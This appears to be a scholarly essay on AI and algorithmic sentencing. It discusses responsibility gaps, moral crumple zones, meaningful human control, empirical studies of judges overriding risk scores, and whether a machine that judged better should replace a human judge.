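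Defenders of such programs reply that a developer can correct an error everywhere at once, while a court system would have to persuade fifty harsh judges one by one. This is a good reply for future cases, but its value depends on how soon someone finds the error. If courts use the program for 2,000 robbers a year, an error found after six months affects 1,000 people, and one found after five years affects 10,000.

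Finding and fixing even a simple arithmetic error can take years. From 2002, software in Washington State gave some prisoners too much time off for good behaviour, and the state released as many as 3,200 people early. A victim's family worked out one prisoner's release date by hand and alerted the prison service in 2012, but the state took about three more years to fix the software.

Nobody can check by calculation whether a crime has been given the right weight. Congress did not reduce the 100-to-1 sentencing ratio between crack and powder cocaine until 2010, and the new law applied only to later sentences. Many people already serving mandatory minimum terms could not ask for shorter ones until another law allowed it in 2018.

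Some programs are also easier to correct than others. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), contrasts programs made of written rules, which people can inspect and correct at any time, with neural networks, which store what they have learned in the strengths of many connections. Language models are neural networks. If one gives too much weight to knives when judging how serious a crime is, its developer can't look up that weight and change it. The developer can retrain the model and test it again, but retraining might also change how it weighs burglary.

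### Can a machine do wrong with nobody to blame?

Matthias's main argument is about who is responsible for what a learning machine does. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The user of an ordinary machine learns from its manual what to expect, and so takes over control from the manufacturer. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

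A machine that keeps learning while people use it fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and his company loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. He calls this a responsibility gap, a case where a machine does harm and it seems unfair to blame any human.

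Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes a similar problem in war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict what it would learn. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not choose the target. It makes no sense to punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He adds that a version of the problem remains even when a human makes the final decision, as when a pilot fires because a computer has marked another plane as an enemy.

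A magistrate who follows a mistaken recommendation is in much the same position as the pilot. Suppose the program recommends five years for a robber because it gives the knife twice the weight it should. The magistrate sees the recommended sentence but not how much the knife contributed to it. The developer's statisticians let past sentences determine that weight, and the court administration bought a program that had passed its tests.

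But a sentencing program is less autonomous than Sparrow's aircraft, which forms its own goals and revises them in battle. If Khong and Ho are right about how Malaysia's program works, it applies weights that a computer calculated from cases and personal details that people selected. Sparrow accepts that an officer who uses a merely unpredictable weapon is responsible for the results, just as one who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. Likewise, a court that adopts a program knowing it will sometimes be wrong accepts that risk on behalf of the people it sentences.

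Some philosophers think the worry is mistaken or exaggerated. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology does not create responsibility gaps, because our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new machines. Peter Königs accepts that gaps can arise but thinks they need not concern us much. Champagne (2025) reports in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that Königs still blames anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm, so a gap can arise only if everybody took proper care.

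Champagne thinks this position contradicts itself. He argues that being able to hold people responsible is good because it discourages harm, so a gap in responsibility must be a problem, just as a calamity must be bad for someone. He is right that something is missing when nobody is to blame, but that doesn't show how much it matters. His argument also concerns machines with something like free will, whose makers have no say in what they do, and a program that multiplies facts by weights is not such a machine.

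For sentencing programs, Königs seems mostly right. A developer who never tests whether a defendant's job changes his sentence has been careless, and so has an administration that buys a program without asking which factors it counts. The remaining responsibility gap contains only errors that careful people made in good faith. Courts already tolerate such errors, since hardly anyone would blame a conscientious judge for giving a robber six months too many.

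Secrecy can make a responsibility gap look larger than it is. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept defective and distinguishes "epistemic" gaps, which concern what people can know, from mismatches of control. If a company hides how its program works, someone at the company may well be to blame for a bad weight even though outsiders can't find out who. Disclosing the company's records would solve that problem without a new theory of responsibility.

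John Danaher goes further than Königs. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Some moral choices are tragic because important considerations conflict and no option does justice to all of them. Delegating such a choice to a machine could spare people the burden of having made it. A judge might welcome that relief when choosing between imprisoning a mother of small children and punishing a serious robbery lightly.

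This argument works better for hard choices than for mistakes. A robber who serves an extra year because a program gave the knife double weight gains nothing from the judge's peace of mind. He might agree that nobody deserves blame, but he would still want someone to explain the extra year and remove it from his sentence.

### The nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that people will blame the wrong person, whereas Matthias and Sparrow worry that nobody will be to blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

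One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a headline. The operators' decision made things much worse, but the plant's designers had left them without the information they needed, and its managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began.

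In a courtroom, the human closest to the machine's judgement is the magistrate, whose name is on the sentence. Rules that make judges responsible for a program's errors, such as China's, give them a reason to be careful. But unless the court also gives them the time and information to notice errors, they become crumple zones, taking the blame for mistakes they had little chance of catching.

A magistrate usually has more control than the plant's operators had, because she has the case file and is not in the middle of an emergency. How far it is fair to blame her depends on the error:

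| What the program got wrong | Could the magistrate have noticed? | Who else had control over it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fact, such as a knife that was really a phone | Yes, by comparing the program's inputs with the file | Whoever entered the fact |
| A weight, such as two years for a knife that deserves one | Sometimes, if the total seems too high to her | Whoever chose the past cases, the method or the weights |
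| Like cases treated differently, such as an extra year for being unemployed | Hardly ever, because she sees only one version of the case | The developer and anyone able to run tests |

A human reviewer deserves blame if the case file shows that the robber held a phone rather than a weapon and she never opened the file. But if the program added a year to his sentence because he was unemployed, and only hundreds of test runs could have revealed this, blaming her mainly protects the people who could have run those tests.

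### Tracking and tracing

Lawyers and governments debating autonomous weapons wanted humans to keep "meaningful human control" over decisions to kill, but had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a human present is not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing.

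Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. A system can fail this condition and still give good results for a while. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs in its training data had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

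Some of the language models that Hu and colleagues tested seem to have made the same kind of mistake, because the level of the court affected the sentences they gave even when the facts were identical. A sentencing program that did this would fail the tracking condition.

Tracking applies to the whole system, including the people in it. Suppose the program doesn't take into account that a thief took milk powder for a starving child. The court as a whole still responds to that reason if the magistrate notices it and shortens the sentence, but not if she follows the program's recommendation.

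Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. A program that faithfully applied weights set by a vindictive legislature could satisfy the tracking condition. Kozlovski adds that existing accounts of tracking don't explain what a system should do when the reasons leave a choice open. In such a case, a sentencing program would still print an exact term, such as "four years and two months", which hides the fact that somebody had to choose.

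Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for what it does. That person need not have been at fault at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink knowing he would drive.

Suppose the court had offered the magistrate training on how much weight the program gives to knives, and she skipped it. She is then responsible for following the mistaken recommendation because she chose to skip the training, even if she couldn't have spotted the error on the day. If the court offered no training and the developer kept the weights secret, the court administration and the developer are responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare users to pilots, who should check before a flight that their systems will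 let them do what they ought to do. They argue that designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

A law that simply names the judge as responsible therefore doesn't satisfy the tracing condition, because she also needs the training, information and practical ability to act on that responsibility. Where nobody has these, the people who put the program into use anyway are the obvious ones to blame, so tracing closes much of the responsibility gap that worried Matthias.

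### Blame, liability and answerability

Answerability is the duty to give reasons for a judgement, hear objections to it and correct it. Blame concerns who acted badly, and assigning it would not by itself shorten anyone's sentence. Legal liability concerns who has to pay or face some other legal penalty. A person can be answerable without being to blame or legally liable. For example, a new court president may have to explain and correct a program that her predecessor bought, although she did nothing wrong and owes nobody money.

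Kozlovski discusses a case in which a manager called Herbert rejects a job applicant on a hiring program's recommendation. The program is biased against Black women, but it has official accreditation and Herbert has good reason to trust it. He is not to blame for the discrimination, because he could not have known about it. But he can't explain the rejection, so he has become the program's messenger. In the same way, a magistrate who is legally the judge becomes a messenger if she imposes a program's five-year sentence without knowing how the program arrived at it.

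Judges in many countries are immune from claims for damages, so defendants would usually not lose a right to damages if a machine replaced the judge. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a woman could not sue an Indiana judge who had approved her sterilisation when she was fifteen, without a hearing or her knowledge.

A developer might be easier to sue than a judge, but the law may not recognise the harm. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, but does not list extra months in prison.

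A human judge, then, mainly adds reasons and a route to correction. If she explains that she gave five years because the robber held the knife to the victim's throat, his lawyer can reply that he held it at his side, and an appeal court can decide who is right. Correction is less useful when the court gives no reasons. When Malaysia's High Court shortened Modili's sentence without explaining why, he benefited, but later defendants couldn't tell whether the program had made an error that also affected them.

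Sparrow argues that machines can't be blamed because they can't suffer punishment. This doesn't rule out a machine that answers for its judgements, since a language model can give reasons and change its recommendation in response to an objection. But the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the recommended sentence, as the experiment on defendants' sexual orientation showed. A model also has no authority to release anyone unless a legislature grants it that power.

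Other people could do some of what the judge does. The developer of a program with written rules could print an exact breakdown of every defendant's sentence, such as three years for the robbery, one for the injury and one for the knife. It could also publish its tests of the program and let defence lawyers run their own. But while a company can explain where the year for the knife came from, it has no authority to decide that a knife should add a year.

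A court administration could keep a record of every recommendation, pay for independent audits, hear complaints and suspend the program when it finds an error. It might also formally accept responsibility. Champagne reports that he and Ryan Tonkens have argued a person can accept blame in advance for what a robot will do. In *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, Maximilian Kiener thinks people can also take responsibility after the harm. A public promise to answer for the program's sentences would let defendants know where to complain, but it would be of little use if the administration could not inspect the program or get sentences changed.

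A legislature is the natural body to justify the weights, because it can debate them in public and voters can remove its members. It could also pay compensation and order courts to reopen old cases. But it can't explain to an individual robber why the program counted his victim's broken wrist as serious harm.

With the work divided this way, a prisoner could spend a year being sent from one office to another. Courts could avoid this by letting the appeal court that reviews his sentence hear any complaint about the program and examine the program itself, and not only the magistrate's conduct, as in the Sandakan appeal.

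Such a court could also help people who never appealed. If it found that the program gave knives too much weight, it could order the administration to correct the weight and run every past case again. With good records and a program made of written rules, this would quickly identify everyone whose recommendation had been too high. A court could not do this with a judge who had sentenced robbers to a year too long throughout her career, because she could not decide her old cases again with only that habit changed.

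## Does a human with the last word correct the machine's errors?

Appeals and audits deal with a program's errors after someone has been sentenced. A judge who reviews each recommendation before sentencing could stop the errors from taking effect, and most rules on AI in courts rely on such review. But the judge can also add errors by rejecting correct recommendations.

Suppose a program recommends sentences in 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. One judge corrects 30 of the errors but also overturns 45 of the 900 correct recommendations. That leaves 100 − 30 + 45 = 115 wrong sentences, 15 more than if the court had followed every recommendation. A second judge corrects 60 errors and overturns 18 correct recommendations, which leaves 58 wrong sentences.

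Overrides help only if they mend more cases than they spoil. Counting overrides doesn't show whether they do, because the first judge made 75 and the second 78. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones the judge corrects and s the share of sound ones she overturns. Her overrides reduce the number of errors if

c × e > s × (1 − e)

When the program is wrong in 10% of cases, c has to be more than nine times s. For the first judge it is only six times as large (30% and 5%), and for the second it is thirty times as large (60% and 2%). If the program improves until it is wrong in only 1% of cases, c has to be more than 99 times s, and even the second judge falls short:

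| | Program's errors | Mended | Spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| Second judge | 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| Second judge with the better program | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

So a judge who improves on a mediocre program can make a very good one worse without becoming any less careful.

This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. A judge who takes five years off one absurd sentence and adds a month to each of three sound ones has made more sentences worse than she has improved, but most people would still want her to review the program's sentences. It would be better to compare the months of error she removes with the months she adds.

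### How accurate are risk scores?

The best evidence about overrides comes from risk scores. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A fairly accurate tool may still predict no better than a judge, and even one that predicts better won't improve decisions if judges ignore it.

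Researchers usually measure a tool's accuracy by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for tools used before trial. At 0.73, a tool puts about one such pair in four in the wrong order. Another review found values from 0.42 to 0.82 for tools used at sentencing, or 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

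Comparisons between tools and judges have had mixed results. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues reported that bail judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. In their simulations, a machine-learning program could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. They measured crime mainly by missed court dates. Most tools that courts use are much simpler than that program.

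Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A meta-analysis of 22 studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

### Judges who spared the young

In July 2002, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for many people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. State guidelines recommended jail or prison for all of them. If the score was below a cutoff chosen to pick out the lowest-risk quarter, a ticked box on the judge's form recommended an alternative punishment. Judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

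Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether the box mattered by comparing defendants just below the cutoff with otherwise very similar defendants just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the recommendation influenced judges, although they followed it less than half the time.

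Stevenson and Doleac then compared how outcomes changed after 2002 for defendants who were eligible for a score and those who were not. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones, and the two effects cancelled out. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges imprison the people most likely to reoffend. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

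Part of the explanation is that judges kept sparing young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it greatly raises a defendant's risk score. But judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. In the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), they add that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

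If reoffending is all that matters, many of these overrides were mistakes. But a judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence because he is less to blame is considering something the score doesn't measure. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies overestimated how badly judges predict by counting decisions like this as failed predictions.

Other overrides are harder to defend. The freedom that let judges consider culpability also let them discriminate, and they were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores.

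### Overrides that are worse than chance

Bail is a simpler test because in some places the law allows judges to consider only whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 such cases, which 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

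A strict judge will see less misconduct simply because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared misconduct among those 80 with misconduct among the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. Some of the second group were in jail, so nobody could observe whether they would have committed misconduct if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants who came before more lenient judges.

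They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random when to override it. These judges resemble the first judge in the example, who introduced more errors than she corrected.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They were no more experienced than their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

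The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Sixty-two judges is a small sample for explaining why some are better, but the gap between the best judges and the others makes it doubtful that one rule about overrides can suit every judge.

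### Two randomised trials

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score based on nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal record. Local rules turn it into a bail recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a trial that randomly determined whether the judge saw the PSA in each case. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It also found some signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient to women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

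In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from the same trial. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. So the judge paid some attention to it, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly. A decision counted as wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone without cash bail who then missed court or offended.

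Following the PSA automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. The same was true of following Llama 3, an open language model that the researchers gave the same facts. In Wisconsin, the judge's power to override the PSA therefore protected defendants from needlessly harsh recommendations. But the judge did about as well without the PSA. A court that only checked whether its judges improved on the program's recommendations could miss this and conclude that the arrangement worked.

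*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges were much harsher than the score. In 52.7% of all cases where judges didn't see the PSA, they required cash bail although it recommended release without bail. When judges saw the PSA, the figure was 46.1%. Seeing the recommendation therefore made judges somewhat more lenient, but these raw figures can't show whether the additional releases were right.

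Imai and colleagues also argue that judges need to know how bail would change a defendant's behavior, which risk scores don't predict. A score predicts only what the defendant will do if released without bail. Suppose two defendants each have a 60% chance of being arrested again, and bail would reduce this to 10% for one and leave it unchanged for the other. A judge who releases the second defendant without bail is overriding an accurate prediction, but may well be right to do so.

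### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A judge who accepts everything corrects none of the program's 100 errors. The opposite failure is to disregard good advice, and if a judge ignores the program entirely, she makes the same errors she would have made without it, however accurate it is.

Courts seem to have had more trouble with judges disregarding risk scores than with judges relying on them too much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign of over-reliance in the available evidence, and think this should calm lawyers' fears of automation bias. Their finding is reassuring about the tools researchers have studied, but most of those are American and simple, so it is less reassuring about language models. A judge can easily dismiss a score of 5 out of 6. At the end of a long day, she may find it harder to reject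 a persuasive page from a language model on why a robbery deserves four years. Research on automation bias in other fields suggests that workload affects how people respond to a machine's advice.

A judge may also follow advice that hasn't persuaded her. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. According to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), adding the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases.

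Albright thinks the recommendations reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point out that the algorithm recommended release. Stevenson and Doleac suggest a similar explanation for Virginia, where sentences for sex offenders became shorter overall even though a separate score for them could only authorise longer ones. A low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient.

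The same incentive could push sentences up. When a program publicly recommends four years for a robber, a judge who thinks two would be right has to be willing to defend the shorter sentence if he robs someone again. So she may impose four years without believing the robbery was that serious.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies are written on the assumption that people can do this, although the evidence suggests they cannot. Green and Kak (2021), in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, point out that it is odd to ask people to supervise tools that governments adopted to make up for people's shortcomings. Green also told the Financial Times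 that overseers "are on a tight schedule", according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

His second objection is that a rule requiring human oversight can make a faulty tool seem acceptable. Suppose a court learns that its program adds a year to the sentences of unemployed defendants. The court would have to repair the program or stop using it if its output were final, but when a judge has the last word, the court administration can say that she is free to ignore the extra year. She doesn't see what the program would have recommended if the defendant had a job, so she can't tell which part of the sentence to ignore. Green (2021) argues that such policies let agencies and the companies that sell algorithms avoid accountability for the harm their tools do.

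Malaysian magistrates often depart from their sentencing program's recommendations, but this doesn't answer Green's argument, because nobody has shown that they do so when the program is wrong.

Green overstates his first objection if he means that nobody can oversee an algorithm. A tenth of the bail judges improved on their algorithm, and the judge in Wisconsin did better than the PSA. His second objection doesn't depend on the first, since even a good overseer can't justify a tool whose faults she can't see.

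He proposes moving the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved. For a sentencing program, the natural evidence would be a trial like the one in Wisconsin, but it is unclear what would count as an error in such a trial.

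### Scoring an override of a moral weight

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk scores for their review partly because missed court dates and new offences are fairly clear benchmarks. Researchers can observe many of the outcomes that a score predicts, but the police don't learn of every crime, and no one can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved outside.

No such benchmark exists when a human overrides a program's moral weighting of a crime. Suppose a program recommends four years for a robbery, and the judge gives five because she thinks the program gave too little weight to the victim's fear. Angelova and colleagues' method can't show which sentence was better, because it needs a record of what defendants did after release.

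The finding that 90% of judges made things worse therefore doesn't carry over to judgements of seriousness. Judges might do better at these, because a hearing can reveal threats or confusion that the program's form has no box for, and their leniency towards young people in Virginia suggests that they consider blame. They might also do worse, because judges differ so much over the same case that their overrides could bring back the disparity the program was meant to remove.

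Courts could still catch some bad overrides by giving the same case and the same recommendation to two judges who don't consult each other. If one judge raises the recommended sentence and the other lowers it, at least one of them has moved away from the just sentence, whatever that sentence is. If both judges override the program in 100 cases and move in opposite directions in 60 of them, at least 60 of their 200 overrides, or 30%, were in the wrong direction.

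This test gives only the minimum number of wrong overrides. The other 140 might also be wrong, because two judges can share a prejudice and override the machine in the same direction. A court could also compare overrides with the average sentence of a large panel, but it would then count a judge as mistaken whenever she noticed something the panel had missed.

### Designs for human review

One way to reduce automation bias is for the judge to write down the sentence she would give before she sees the program's recommendation. Experiments show that the numbers judges choose drift towards numbers they have just seen, and writing hers down first keeps the program's number from influencing it. This also gives the court a record of her initial view, which it can use to see how often the program changes her mind and in which direction.

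The drawback is that people may stick to their first answer. In an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases when they saw an algorithm's advice. The participants were not judges, and they were predicting behaviour rather than weighing seriousness. But if judges are similar, under this design they would be protected from the program's errors but lose most of its benefits. A court could require the judge to explain any large gap between her initial sentence and the program's, whichever she finally chooses.

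The program could also give reasons. If its breakdown adds a year for a knife, the judge can notice that the robber was actually holding a phone. But the reports that judges received in Wisconsin, Utah and Angelova and colleagues' city already listed the facts behind the scores. The PSA brought no significant improvement in Wisconsin, and most judges in Angelova and colleagues' city overrode the algorithm badly. None of these studies compared reports with and without such details, so they show only that reasons aren't enough, not that they're useless. A language model's stated reasons may also differ from what actually produced its answer.

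Requiring the judge to give reasons would probably change her behaviour more. In Virginia, judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the range in the state's guidelines, and about 80% of sentences fell within it. They followed less than half of the recommendations for an alternative punishment. They could ignore these without explanation because the guidelines' usual sentence still counted as compliant. The comparison is rough, since judges may have agreed more with the ranges than with the recommendations. Requiring reasons only for departures also discourages good departures. It would be fairer to ask for a short explanation when the judge agrees with the program too, at least in a random sample of cases.

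Public pressure does little to improve how judges use algorithmic recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

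A court could also show the program's answer only in the cases where it helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that, to prevent new offences, the Wisconsin judge should have seen the PSA only for defendants with high scores on every measure. Even this would have improved about one decision in a hundred. Nobody could use outcomes to work out the right cases for a program that weighs seriousness, though a court might reasonably use it only for common offences with many precedents.

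A second judge could hear the cases in which the first judge and the program disagree. Suppose the first judge in the opening example makes her 75 overrides, and a colleague decides whether each one stands. If he upholds 24 of the 30 good ones and only 15 of the 45 bad ones, the number of errors falls from 115 to

100 − 24 + 15 = 91

That is slightly better than the program alone, and he has to hear only 75 of the 1,000 cases. If he can't tell good overrides from bad ones and upholds half of each, about 107 or 108 errors remain. That is fewer than 115, but only because he has cancelled half of a bad judge's overrides. The second judge's overrides were mostly good, so the same colleague would raise the number of errors from 58 to 79.

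A second judge who sees only disagreements also never sees the 70 errors that the first judge accepted. To find those, the court would have to send him some cases in which the first judge and the program agreed, without telling him what they had decided.

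## If the machine judged better, should a human still decide?

Courts can't yet tell whether judges improve on a program's moral weights when they override them. Even if courts could tell, and the program's weights turned out to be better, many critics would still want a human to set the sentence. The strength of their case depends partly on what "better" means.

### Three standards of better

A program might judge better than a human judge by coming closer to what the average judge would decide, to what the public would think on reflection, or to a moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks. Suppose judges would give the man who defrauded the pensioner three years on average, a few hundred citizens who had studied and debated the case would settle on four, and he in fact deserves five. If a program gives him three years, its sentence is exactly right by the first standard, one year too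 short by the second and two years too short by the third.

Ryberg (2025), in *Artificial intelligence at sentencing*, argues that we shouldn't measure a sentencing program by how closely it matches human judges, since a program makes no mistake by giving six months where bias led a judge to give eight. He thinks a program does better than judges if its sentences fit our best ethical theory of punishment more closely than theirs do. But philosophers haven't agreed on that theory, and most of the proposed theories don't settle whether someone deserves six months or eight.

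He concludes that nobody can yet show that a program sentences well enough to replace a judge, although we can reject an absurd one, such as a program that gives every tenth thief a life sentence. A program that only advises raises the same problem, because someone still has to determine whether judges sentence better with its advice.

The legal scholar Vincent Chiao proposes comparing sentencing programs with what judges actually do, rather than with an ideal that no court has reached. Van Wingerden and Plesničar (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, reply that we can't call a change an improvement unless we know which ideal it moves towards. This is true of sentences as a whole, but people with different ideals can still agree on some improvements. No serious theory of punishment justifies adding a year to a robber's sentence because the judge dislikes the robber's accent,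 so removing that year is an improvement under all of them.

A program can also make fewer errors than judges and still be worse. Ryberg makes this point about risk scores by comparing them to Covid tests. A false alarm keeps someone at home for a few days, while a missed infection can spread the disease, so a slightly less accurate test may be better if it misses fewer infections. The same applies to sentencing. Suppose that out of 1,000 sentences, a program makes 100 too long and none too short, while judges make 50 too long and 100 too short. The judges make more errors, but they do better if an overlong sentence is more than twice as bad as one that is too short by the same amount.

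### Does moral truth depend on us?

Philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong independently of what people think. The answer affects whether a machine could be right when people, after careful thought, still disagree with it.

| View of morality | What makes a machine's judgement better | If people reflect carefully and still disagree with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks | It is closer to the truth | The machine may be right |
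| Moral truth is what people would accept after careful reflection | It predicts that reflection more accurately | The machine is wrong |
| There are only attitudes, and no moral truths | It fits the attitudes of whoever is assessing it | People have to decide whose attitudes count |

The first view, moral realism, offers the strongest case for the machine. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, Americans who helped a slave escape could go to prison for up to six months. A machine that judged they had done nothing wrong would have been right, even though federal courts were punishing people for helping.

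But it would have been hard to prove to those courts that the machine was right. The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that we can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but have no such independent check on someone's moral judgement. We could test a machine on comparisons about which nearly everyone is confident, such as murder against littering, and give it some trust if it did well. But a robbery is hard to compare with a fraud because the considerations that settle the easy cases conflict, so a good record on easy cases is weak evidence about the hard ones.

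On the second view, the machine forecasts what we would conclude ourselves. A court could partly test the forecast by asking randomly chosen citizens to study a case, hear both sides and discuss it, then comparing their answer with the machine's. Using the machine might save a lot of time, but the conclusion of a good enough discussion would always override the machine's.

On the third view, calling a machine's judgment better means approving of its attitudes. The machine can still correct factual errors and inconsistencies, but who should decide becomes a question about authority among people. Of the three views, therefore, only realism could justify letting a machine overrule considered human opinion, but it is also the view on which it would be hardest to know that the machine should have that power.

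### Volokh's test

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes a practical test that doesn't require a theory of punishment. A program and, say, ten average judges write opinions on the same ten cases. A panel of ten experts then assesses the opinions without knowing which ones the program wrote. If the program does at least as well as the average judge, it is good enough. It doesn't have to beat the best judges, because courts can't hire only the best. Volokh calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in American folklore who beat a steam drill.

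Volokh would judge a program by its output, however it produces it. He imagines two programs, Hal and Robby. Hal applies legal rules, while Robby generates millions of possible opinions and picks one by comparing them with the precedents. If a panel finds Robby's opinions more convincing, Volokh thinks we should use Robby. People who want compassion can ask the panel which opinions are the most compassionate, and so get compassionate judgments even if no machine can be compassionate.

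Once a program has passed the test, Volokh would promote it from adviser to judge, just as a law firm stops checking a junior lawyer's drafts when it makes her a partner. He accepts that this would require constitutional changes in the United States, and he suggests trying AI first in arbitration, where both sides can consent to it.

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) replies that a program could predict a good judge's decisions perfectly and still be unfit to judge. Its predictions would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, while a valid decision must rest on the right kind of rationale. This is a serious objection to programs that fail on unusual cases, as older language models did when researchers changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully", but it is less convincing against a program that also gets those cases right.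 And as Volokh points out, human judges often can't say with confidence why they reached a decision.

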